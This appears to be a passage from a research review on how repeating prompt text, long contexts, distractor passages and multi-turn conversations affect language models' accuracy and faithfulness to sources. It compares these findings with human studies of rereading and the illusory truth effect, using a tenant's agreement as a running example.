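The variable sums are the most relevant to faithfulness, because the values appear only in the prompt. A wrong total means the model either used a wrong value or added incorrectly.

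Du and colleagues attribute these losses to the length of the input itself. More precisely, the masked test shows that distance lowers accuracy, since the model uses the same tokens as in the short prompt and only their positions are further apart. But distance can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers put the facts right before the question and 30,000 spaces in front of both, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The models could attend to those spaces, which may have diluted their attention a little.

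Blank space hurt larger models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right with 30,000 spaces. On GSM8K, GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, while Gemini rose from 83.2% to 89.4%. A Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions but lost only 6 points on GSM8K, so something other than length, perhaps the format of its answers, may have caused the larger drop.

Larger models also commonly do worse on longer inputs made up of real documents. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report, found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of them also made up answers more often about things that were not in the documents, and the rate for GLM 4.5 Air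 rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. But the longer contexts also contained more documents, so these results combine the effects of length and distraction.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant text first, then gave it a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays. GPT-4o's accuracy on one of RULER's question sets rose less, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

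Most of Mistral's gain came from removing the filler. Reciting also raised its accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler, so seeing the problem restated may have helped a little too. Reciting loses whatever the model leaves out, as does the method in which Agrawal and colleagues had models pick out pages first. Du and colleagues left out the open models' RULER scores because failed recitations pulled them below the scores with the ordinary prompt.

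### Passages that resemble the right one

Even one unrelated sentence can lower a model's score for the right answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" before "The capital of Germany is". The score for "Berlin", which the model converts into a probability, fell by 2.3. The false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered it only slightly more, by 2.6. In five open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the researchers traced part of the damage to attention heads that shifted from the question to the added sentence and then contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads from reading the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy.

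Unrelated text doesn't always do harm. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites an earlier finding that random passages didn't harm the answers of RAG systems, while similar passages made them worse. In the tests in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8% with no added text, 70.8% with random documents, and 48.0% with material chosen to be misleading. The loss depended heavily on the task. The score fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions that combine several documents, but by less than two points on another set of search questions.

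In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) held the length of the text constant within each test, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and varied how much of the text resembled the answer. Their hard distractors were passages that a search program found for the question but that did not contain the answer. On one version of Natural Questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in performance came from the first tenth of hard distractors.

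The way models divide their attention can explain this. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that find answers, a token in a hard distractor received about 340 times as much attention weight as a token of bland filler. If hard distractors make up 10% of the text, their combined weight is 0.1 × 340 = 34, and the filler's is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The distractors then already hold 97% of the weight outside the right passage, so replacing the remaining filler with more of them can't raise that share by much. The total weight still grows, but the right passage has already lost most of its share.

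Gao and colleagues also shortened 131,000-token contexts in steps, removing mostly hard distractors in one test and random passages in the other. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors worked better only once almost none were left. A program that filters search results may therefore improve answers mainly by shortening the context. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a very small test with 15 questions and 50 distractors. The model answered all 15 correctly when none of the distractors were easily confused passages, 10 when one was, and 5 when two were.

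The newest controlled results include models from 2026. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave models the pages needed to answer 144 questions about changing facts, then added distracting pages. The amount of added text was similar each time, and all the models used high reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

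| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| The same kinds plus falsified pages, web addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same pages with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, neither the number of outdated pages nor the position of the right page made a significant difference. The content of the pages mattered much more. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had similar trouble. When they searched the web themselves, most of their failures came after they had found the evidence.

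Some of this loss is not unfaithfulness, because a model that repeats a figure from a falsified page is faithful to that page. With the addresses hidden, the model also has fewer clues about which page to trust. Two people who checked 30 of the questions could still identify the right answer to each, which suggests that the task was usually possible. When a reasoning model removed doubtful pages beforehand, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when the addresses were visible, but GLM-4.7-Flash's score fell from 34.8% to 19.8%.

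*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of faithfulness. One question, for example, asked for California's minimum wage on a date in 2015, but the accompanying text gave a true statement about 2016. The statement doesn't answer the question, and the options included "insufficient information". Six open models still switched to the figure for the wrong year, place or person in 29.3% of cases, after answering the same questions correctly without any text. When the researchers added the right passage, the rate fell to 0.9%. A passage that made a false claim about the right date misled the models in 75.4% of cases when it appeared alone, and in 21.0% when the right passage was also present.

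In the tenant's agreement, clause 9 is this kind of true but irrelevant passage, because its thirty-day period applies to repairs. These results suggest that clause 9 is most likely to mislead a model when a search returns it without clause 14. However, the test used very short contexts, and finding clause 14 among hundreds of clauses is harder.

False passages misled the models in 38.1% of cases when they came before the right passage, but in only 3.9% when they came after it. Full repetition would put the false passage both before and after the right one, and Wang, Chu and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

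Training can make models more resistant to documents that don't contain the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding such documents lowered scores by 30% to 40% compared with giving no documents. After the model was trained on examples that included them, the drop was 10%.

### Agents that repeat a failed action

Sometimes the repeated text is a mistake the model made. An agent is a model that acts through a program, for instance by writing a command that creates a file. The program runs the command, adds the command and its result to the context, and prompts the model for the next step. If the command fails, the model's next input includes the failed command again, along with an error message.

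Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested how seeing a bad command fail affects the probability a model gives it, using six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The average probability of the bad command, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the models saw it fail to 0.54 afterward. If the models had always picked the most likely token, they would have written exactly that command in 19% of cases after seeing it fail and in none before.

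Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one that only confirmed the program had received the command. The neutral message produced 83% of the effect, so most of the harm came from having the command in the context, not from the error message. More detailed error messages made no clear difference. In both models tested, recording the same failure twice made the model more than 20 times as likely to repeat the command as recording it once. Quoting the command again inside a single error message made a repeat nearly four times as likely in SmolLM2-135M but had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

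Deleting the failed step seems like an obvious fix. Gumaan compared it with other remedies by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks:

| What the program does after a failure | Failed commands that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the command and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 24% | 58% |
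| Replaces the command with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps both but blocks the model from writing the same command | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |

Deletion did so badly because it restored the exact context in which the model had made the mistake. The model always chose the most likely token, so the same context led to the same command. Deletion would probably do less harm if the model chose tokens with some randomness. Reducing repeats didn't increase the number of solved tasks, partly because this very small model often wrote ordinary prose where the program expected a command. With only 24 tasks, differences of two or three solved tasks mean little.

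Showing a source again and showing an error again may well trigger the same tendency to copy. If showing clause 14 again makes "sixty days" more likely, the answer becomes more faithful. But a failed command is in the context as something to avoid, so making its wording more likely defeats the purpose. The error message has to outweigh the tendency to copy the command, and in these small models it usually didn't. This work didn't test whether it does in large current models.

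The same problem could arise if the tenant objects to the answer "thirty days" and then pastes in the whole conversation again, because this would repeat the wrong answer along with the agreement. Starting over with the identical prompt might produce the wrong answer again. A new prompt that leaves out "thirty days" and adds clause 14 at the end avoids both problems, because it changes the context and adds text the model should copy.

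### Doubling a short prompt and a long one

These losses conflict less than they seem to with the benchmark gains from two copies. Wang's curves mostly fall after three or more copies. Du and colleagues added uninformative filler, and Gao and colleagues added passages that competed with the right one. A second copy of a useful prompt adds relevant text, and each of its tokens can attend to the whole first copy. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm from extra length should depend on the prompt's original length.

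Suppose the tenant has one prompt of 500 tokens, with clause 14, a few neighbouring clauses and the question. Another has 100,000 tokens and contains the entire folder of agreements, letters and emails. Clause 14 takes up 60 tokens and stands in the middle of each. The table compares full repetition with adding only clause 14 at the end:

| | 500-token prompt | 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
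| Length after full repetition | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Length after adding clause 14 | 560 | 100,060 |
| Distance from the last clause 14 to the end, full repetition | about 250, as before | about 50,000, as before |
| Distance from the last clause 14 to the end, clause added | under 60 | under 60 |
| Extra pairs of tokens for attention, full repetition | 375,250 | 15 billion |
| Extra pairs of tokens for attention, clause added | 31,830 | 6 million |

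Full repetition doesn't bring the clause closer to the answer, but this hardly matters in the short prompt, where the clause is only 250 tokens away. The 500 extra tokens are also far fewer than the 3,750 in the smallest masked test by Du and colleagues, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by between 1.7 and 11.3 points. Trying a second copy therefore carries little risk.

In the long prompt, the last copy of the clause is still 50,000 tokens from the end, and the context has grown by 100,000 tokens. The 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points over about the same increase, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the comparison is rough because they received new text rather than copies. The doubled prompt would also no longer fit in a model limited to 128,000 tokens. The closest direct evidence is from the small model that Widjaja and colleagues tested on RULER. Full repetition helped it a little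 at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens but not at 16,000.

Repeating the full prompt also copies every distractor. Suppose clause 14 has an attention weight of 20, ten similar clauses have 5 each, and everything else in the folder has 30 in total. Clause 14 then gets 20% of the attention. Doubling the whole prompt leaves that share at 20% (40 out of 200), while adding a second copy of only clause 14 raises it to 33% (40 out of 120). This calculation ignores position and anything the second copy gains from drawing on the first, but it shows why repeating the right excerpt suits a long prompt better than repeating everything.

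## What rereading does for human readers

People who read a text twice in a row often remember a little more of it a few minutes later. Much of that advantage can disappear within days, and it may never appear with real textbook chapters. Rereading can also help people judge which texts they have understood. Most of this research tested memory after people had put the text away, whereas a model still has the whole text when it answers, so we can infer little from it about whether a second copy should help a model. Repeating a claim makes both people and models more likely to accept it. This unwelcome effect is the parallel with the most evidence on both sides.

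### Reading the same text twice

In *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts*, Callender and McDaniel (2009) compared one reading with two under conditions close to ordinary studying. Students read textbook chapters or a Scientific American article to learn the material, then answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions or wrote summaries. Across four experiments, with a few exceptions, an immediate second reading did not significantly improve their results, regardless of their reading ability.

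Students may read a text less attentively the second time. MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod (2024) describe two versions of this explanation in *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video*. Rawson (2012), who found a benefit from rereading in a study similar to Callender and McDaniel's, suggested from reading times that Callender and McDaniel's students had skimmed the text the second time. Phillips and colleagues (2016), who like Callender and McDaniel found no benefit, interrupted readers to ask whether they were still thinking about the text, and found that their minds wandered more during the second reading.

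In an experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, students read the transcript of a short lecture twice, taking about as long the second time as the first. They scored higher on a test than students who watched a video of the lecture once or twice. But no group read the transcript only once, so the experiment can't show how much the second reading added.

Rawson and Kintsch (2005) showed that the value of rereading depends on when students reread and when they are tested. Their students read a 1,730-word text about carbon sequestration once, twice in a row, or twice with a week in between. Some took a test of recall and comprehension right after their last reading, and others took it two days later. On the immediate test, students who had read the text twice in a row did better than those who had read it once, but those who had waited a week to reread did not. On the delayed test, the students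 who had waited a week did best.

The gain on the immediate test conflicts with most of Callender and McDaniel's results. Differences in the texts, the questions or the students' effort could each explain the conflict. The benefit of waiting between readings has more support. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) combined 317 experiments on spaced study and found that the best gap between sessions grows with the time until the final test. Scientific American's *What Works, What Doesn't* summarizes 254 studies and gives average scores of 47% after spaced study and 37% after study in a single session. Some of this research didn't use texts, including one classic experiment on Spanish vocabulary.

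With texts, the gap between readings can also be too long. In *Distributed rereading can hurt the spacing effect in text memory* (2008), students who reread a long text after four days remembered more of it two days later than students who reread it immediately. Students who waited three and a half weeks to reread it had no such advantage. One explanation is that a second reading helps most when readers have to recall the first, which takes some effort after four days and may be impossible after three weeks.

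Reading several texts on a subject can help people remember more than rereading one text. In *Comparing the effectiveness of multiple text reading and rereading on knowledge retention*, Seban, Urban and Sikl (2025) assigned 186 psychology students to read several texts, reread one text, or read one text once. A day later, the first two groups scored similarly, slightly above the students who had read once. A week later, the students who had read several texts scored highest, and the rereaders still outscored those who had read once.

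### Recalling the text instead

*Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) compared rereading a text with trying to recall it without looking. In the first experiment, 120 students studied two passages of about 260 words, on the sun and on sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then spent another seven minutes on each passage, rereading one and writing down what they remembered of the other, without being corrected.

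On a test five minutes later, students remembered 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had recalled. After two days the order had reversed, with 54% for rereading and 68% for recall. After a week the figures were 42% and 56%.

In the second experiment, 180 students divided four periods between reading and recall:

| How students used the four periods | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
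|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in all four | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Reading in one, recalling in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The students who had read the passage about 14 times remembered the most after five minutes and the least after a week. Seeing the text again can't explain the benefit of recall, because the students who practiced recalling it saw it far less often. But the experiments only compare rereading with recall. They have no group that read the passage just once, so they don't show that rereading is useless.

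### Judging one's own understanding

A reader who knows which parts of a text are still unclear can go back to them. Researchers test how well people judge their own understanding by having them read several texts, predict their test score on each, and then take the tests. They calculate how well each reader's predictions match the order of that reader's scores, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relationship. Readers usually judge their understanding poorly, with an average of about 0.24.

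*The rereading effect* (Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede, 2000) reports two experiments in which people who read the texts twice made better predictions than people who read them once. The median match after rereading was 0.60. The usual explanation is that the text takes less effort to follow the second time, which leaves readers more capacity to notice what they don't understand.

Later results are weaker. In *To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) combined six comparisons of rereading with reading once. Rereading improved readers' judgements by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.61, so the true effect could be close to zero. Moss and Wong (2021), in *Metacomprehension and regressions during reading and rereading*, did not find the usual improvement in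 judgements. Their eye-tracking data did show a similar effect, in that the relationship between looking back and test scores changed with rereading.

Prinz and colleagues also checked whether rereading improved comprehension itself, and found no significant effect on average. In four of the six comparisons, the effect was between −0.11 and 0 standard deviations. The other two effects, 0.42 and 1.34, come from the experiments by Rawson and colleagues, in which test scores rose from 52% to 59% and from 70% to 86%.

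Readers can judge better in this sense and still be overconfident. A reader who expects 9, 8 and 7 points out of ten on three texts and scores 6, 5 and 4 has ranked the texts correctly but overestimated each score by three points. Seban and colleagues found that rereaders became more confident with each reading and overestimated what they knew, while students who read several texts underestimated it. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who only reread were the most confident that they would remember the passage a week later, but they remembered the least.

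### Looking back, and reading for a new purpose

People also reread on a smaller scale, often moving their eyes back to an earlier word while reading a sentence. To test whether this helps, Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014) covered each word as soon as the reader's eyes had passed it. Readers could still look back, but they saw only the mask. They understood the sentences less well than in normal reading, even when the sentences were not ambiguous. The moving mask may also have distracted them, so the lack of a second look may not explain the whole loss.

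A sentence like "While the tenant paid the deposit sat in the agent's account" shows why looking back can matter. Most readers first assume the tenant paid the deposit. When they reach "sat", that reading fails, and they return to where they went wrong. This second look is short, it comes at the moment of confusion, and the reader chooses where to look.

A new purpose can also change what people take from a text. Pichert and Anderson (1977) had people read a story about two boys who skip school and spend the day at one boy's house. Some read it as if they were burglars and others as if they wanted to buy the house. Those who read as burglars remembered more about things worth stealing, while those who read as buyers remembered more about the condition of the house, such as its leaking roof.

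Anderson and Pichert (1978) then asked people who had already recalled the story to switch roles and recall it again. Without seeing the story again, the participants recalled details that they had left out before and that mattered to the new role. The details were already in memory, and the new role helped people retrieve them. So when someone rereads a contract with a new question in mind and finds something new, part of the benefit may come from the question alone.

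### Repeated statements seem truer

Repetition affects belief as well as memory. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, on each of three occasions two weeks apart. The students rated each statement from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to be true. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

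A common explanation is that a repeated statement feels familiar, and people mistake familiarity for truth. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) tested this by pairing statements with trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Remembering that a statement came from an untrustworthy source gives people a reason to reject it, but participants still rated such statements as truer than completely new ones, unless the sources were especially easy to remember. Memory of the source and familiarity with the statement affected the ratings independently.

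Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter, and repeated statements scored about 0.49 standard deviations higher than new ones. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer.

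Repetition bias in people closely resembles repetition bias in models. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, extra copies of a claim swayed models even when the claim came from a poor source or contradicted what the models had learned. The second encounter had a larger effect than the third in Hasher and colleagues' ratings, as it did in many of the model experiments.

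But the usual explanation for people does not apply to the models. Participants in Begg and colleagues' experiments had to remember who had said what, and they resisted repetition when they remembered this well. The models had the tables and the names of their sources in context when they answered, so they could not have forgotten the source. A person with three tables would probably notice that two were identical, but the copy still swayed the models. The two effects look alike but probably have different causes, so a remedy for one, such as making the source easier for people to remember, may not work for the other.

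### The same repeated text, given to people and to models

Two studies compared people and models directly on repeated text. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people short passages from spoken stories, one word at a time, repeating each passage up to three times without a break. Every 13 words or so, participants saw the last ten words and typed their guess for the next one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicted the same words.

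On the first presentation, mostly the same words were easy or hard for the model and the people. The correlation between their scores on one passage was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while the model was almost perfect after seeing the passage once.

Vaidya and colleagues traced this to induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If the house rule "Pets allowed except dogs" is given twice, the second "Pets" is at position 5. An induction head there attends to "allowed" at position 2 and predicts it as the next word. This requires matching words but not understanding the rule.

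The researchers then changed the attention in one layer to favour recent words, with earlier words fading gradually, as they do in human memory. This made the model's predictions for later presentations worse, and so closer to the human ones.

Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tested the analogy in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading*, using eye-movement recordings from 360 adults. Each adult read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them, with a different question about each paragraph. In ordinary reading, people look longer at words with higher surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is, which *PARTREP* uses to choose which tokens to repeat.

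For the second reading, the researchers calculated surprisal in two ways. When the model received only the earlier words of the paragraph, as if the paragraph were new, surprisal still predicted how long people looked at each word, though less well than on a first reading. When the model received the whole paragraph and then the paragraph again, which is closer to what the readers had experienced, surprisal fell almost to zero and, in nearly every analysis, no longer predicted reading times.

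In the earlier example, "sixty" had a surprisal of 3.9. In a second copy of the clause, the model might give it a probability of 99%, which is a surprisal of 0.01. A person rereading the clause would still slow down a little at an unexpected number. The readers in the experiment seem to have remembered only part of the wording, while the models could copy all of it.

The pattern was the same across 30 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect because people read at least three other paragraphs between the two readings, whereas most models received the copies back to back. When the researchers put the intervening paragraphs into the context of their smallest model, the result was similar. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones are unlikely to be more humanlike in this respect. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025)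 describes near-perfect memory for earlier words as one of two reasons models' predictions increasingly differ from people's.

Neither experiment measured how accurately questions were answered or how faithful the answers were to a source. A model can predict every word of a second copy and still misuse the text, just as Llama-3.1-8B, in Du and colleagues' tests, could recite problems that it failed to solve.

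### A person's second reading and a model's

Suppose the tenant reads the agreement on Monday and again on Thursday, when the question of notice comes up. By Thursday the tenant has forgotten much of the wording, and the second reading restores it. A model that receives the agreement twice in one prompt has lost nothing between the copies, because the first copy is still in its context. Putting other text between the copies doesn't make time pass for the model as it does for a person. The findings about timing therefore have no clear counterpart in models.

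The research on students' recall is also no reason to expect that restating a source helps a model. Roediger and Karpicke's students had to produce the passage without seeing it, and the benefit appeared in their memory days later. A model that restates clause 14 before answering copies from text that it can still use, and its parametric memory doesn't change. Restating may still help, as some of the experiments with quotations suggest.

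A more important difference is that human readers choose what to reread. If the tenant doesn't understand why clause 14 is "subject to clause 30", they can reread just those two clauses. With full repetition, the user decides to repeat all thirty pages before the model has processed any of them. Repeating an excerpt is closer to what a person does, particularly when the model chooses the pages itself, as in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues.

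Reasoning mode could come even closer to human rereading, because a model can return to a clause at any point in its written steps. But the restatements that Hao and colleagues counted came at the start of a solution, before any difficulty arose, and the researchers prompted the later looks back. These results don't show whether a model looks back more often at the places that cause it trouble, as human readers do. One could test this by comparing how often its written steps return to a clause when that clause is clear and when it conflicts with another.

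Students who reread became more confident, and repetition had a similar effect on at least one model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 chose "uncertain" far less often after three copies of a sentence than after one. The researchers who studied students also compared their confidence with what they later remembered. A similar test for a model would check whether repetition changes how well its "uncertain" answers identify the questions it gets wrong.

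There is some evidence that both people and models reinterpret earlier words on a second pass. A reader who looks back at "paid" after reaching "sat" understands it differently the second time. When a model is given a second copy of the sentence, its processing of "paid" can likewise draw on the whole sentence, and Springer and colleagues showed that models make use of this. But nobody in these studies gave the same sentences to people and models. A direct test would use sentences that mislead readers at first and compare how much a second copy helps models with how much looking back helps people.

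Seban and colleagues' result with several texts resembles the finding by Ross and colleagues that four different documents helped models while exact copies did not, but the timing weakens the resemblance. Students who read several texts had an advantage over rereaders after a week but not after a day, which suggests that variety made their memories last longer. The models answered with all the documents in their context, so lasting memory can't explain their gain.

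The human research comes closest to a practical suggestion when it gives readers a new purpose. Anderson and Pichert's readers found more in the same story once they had a different role, and some models found a string of characters much more reliably when the question also came before the list. In both cases, the question changed while the text stayed the same. The similarity doesn't extend to how people and models read. Gruteke Klein and colleagues showed half of their participants the question before the paragraph. Adding that question to the model's context did not improve how well its surprisal scores predicted the time these participants spent looking at each word.

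## Evidence from conversations, products and developers' guidance

Outside experiments, people mostly repeat text because a conversation has gone wrong or grown long. In the main simulation of such conversations, two models performed worse when they received a task in pieces. Restating the whole task at the end recovered about half of the lost performance, and giving them everything in one fresh message recovered nearly all of it. The evidence from products is weaker, because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes detailed advice on long documents but few figures, and practitioners' reports lack controls. Very little of this evidence measures faithfulness to a document.

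### A task revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asked how long before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then added in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. Rewording explains little of the loss, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces in a single message.

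The models often answered before they had all the facts and then relied too heavily on those early answers. Suppose the tenant asks how much notice to give and mentions only two messages later that they moved in four months ago. By then the model may have answered "sixty days", and it may keep that answer even though clause 30 reduces the notice period to thirty days in the first six months. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

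Laban and colleagues tried two repairs on four of their six kinds of task. One restated every piece in a final message, and the other restated all the earlier pieces in each new message. The table shows average scores out of 100:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
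| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, earlier pieces restated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Restating at every message recovered 31% and 18%, respectively, although the paper's text gives a range of 15–20%. Restating at the end works better but is less practical, because there is usually no way to tell in advance which message will be the last.

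GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower with the final restatement than with the single message in the second row, although both contained the same pieces. The conversation also gave the model more chances, because it counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Something earlier in the conversation must therefore have lowered the score, most likely the model's own wrong answers, which stay in the context when the request is restated. Similarly, a failed command in the context made Gumaan's agents more likely to repeat it.

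It is less clear why restating at every message did worse, since its last message also contained the whole task. Fuller early messages may have led the models to commit to an answer sooner, but Laban and colleagues did not test this.

They advise asking the model to collect everything the user has told it, then taking that text to a new conversation. They note that users of the coding tool Cursor already recommended starting new conversations often.

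The simulated user only revealed the next piece of the instructions, whereas a real tenant might object to a wrong answer. Most of the scores also measure accuracy on maths or programming tasks. The task closest to faithfulness was summarising about twenty documents with citations, which the researchers scored for coverage and correct attribution. GPT-4o's score on that task fell from 23.9 to 10.6 when the instructions came in pieces, but the researchers did not try the repairs on it.

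Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can do the tasks but misread what users want. That could explain the premature answers, but it explains less well why much of the loss remained after the user restated everything.

Training may eventually make such repairs unnecessary. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a task split across several messages as they would to the same task in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The paper reports that even the leading models of 2026 still do worse when a task is split up.

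### When the restated message is also a search query

In a RAG system, restating a request changes what the search program looks for as well as what the model reads. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested this with ten models, seven search methods and 750 questions that require combining facts. Revealing a question in pieces lowered answer scores by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. In one conversation, a search for "The series is from the largest city of the state" returned a page about a temple at Sun Moon Lake.

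They then tried the same two repairs on three of the models. Restating everything at the end recovered 92% to 123% of the loss with three of the search methods, but only 7% to 39% with the other four. A figure above 100% means a better score than with the original question. With BM25, a common keyword search, restating the earlier pieces in every message produced worse answers than no repair.

The three methods that fully recovered start by using a language model to pick out names or keywords, so phrases such as "I'm trying to find out" matter less. The others search with the user's wording more directly. BM25 found 45.6% of the necessary passages with the original question but only 18.6% with a query that joined all the pieces. So a restatement that is clear to a model can still be a poor search query.

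Even in pairs of runs where the search found every necessary passage for both versions of the question, the average score was 73.7 with the whole question and 62.1 with the pieces. Handa and Azad attribute this to the models' difficulty in combining evidence from different points in a conversation. But in the set-up they describe, the model receives the earlier messages and its own answers along with only the latest search results, so some of the evidence may no longer have been in its context. Neither of the two repairs they tried brought back the passages from earlier searches, though that would be an obvious repair and the closest one to re-presenting a source.

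These scores measure how closely the answers match reference answers. The models averaged 23 on the original questions without any passages and about 44 with them, so some of their correct answers come from memory.

### Reminders in long conversations

A model can also drift away from instructions that it received at the start. In one of the largest tests of reminders, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 at seven points in each of 1,200 conversations. The average began at 26 to 28 in every condition and then fell:

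| Reminder | Average score at the end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full description again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| An instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than referring to it, but neither effect lasted. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. With reminders on a fixed schedule, scores changed by less than one point on average from one rating to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by about five points if none did. Giving reminders only after the ratings showed a drift worked no better overall than following the schedule.

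The targeted instruction did best by a wide margin, but the scoring favored it. The model that wrote it saw the rating for each symptom and knew which ones to raise or lower, and the final score was the sum of those ratings. The instruction also gave the model playing the role new information, while the other reminders only repeated or referred to the description. The tenant could do the equivalent by writing "Your last answer gave thirty days, but clause 14 requires sixty", which works only if somebody has noticed the mistake.

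Following a persona is different from reporting a source accurately, so these percentages may not apply to documents. But the experiment suggests that one reminder early in a long conversation may not be enough.

Another approach, described in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to keep standing instructions at the start of the context and shorten the conversation history. The program preserves the user's messages, compresses the model's replies and leaves out old exchanges that seem irrelevant. On a benchmark of long conversations, this raised the average judge's score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10 and made responses almost three times as fast. The gain reflects both the fixed instructions and the shorter history, and the results from Laban and colleagues suggest that removing old replies could account for a good part of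 it.

### Anthropic's advice and the figures behind it

For prompts with more than about 20,000 tokens of documents or data, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the documents at the top and the question, instructions and examples below them. The guide covers the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and describes this order as better for all of them, but doesn't quantify the benefit. An older Anthropic page, from when Claude 3 was current, reported a benefit of "up to 30%" in tests from putting the question at the end. That figure is a maximum, and it applies to models that are now several generations old.

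The current advice on long documents doesn't include putting the question both before and after the text. In the 2023 lost-in-the-middle experiments, doing so helped models greatly with looking up strings but hardly at all with answering questions about documents.

The guide also recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts of a long document before it carries out the task. The published measurement of this technique is old too. Anthropic (2023) combined it with worked examples about other parts of the document and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Claude 2's score rose from 0.939 to 0.961, eliminating more than a third of its errors. The experiments by other researchers described earlier also support quoting, though not for the newest Claude models.

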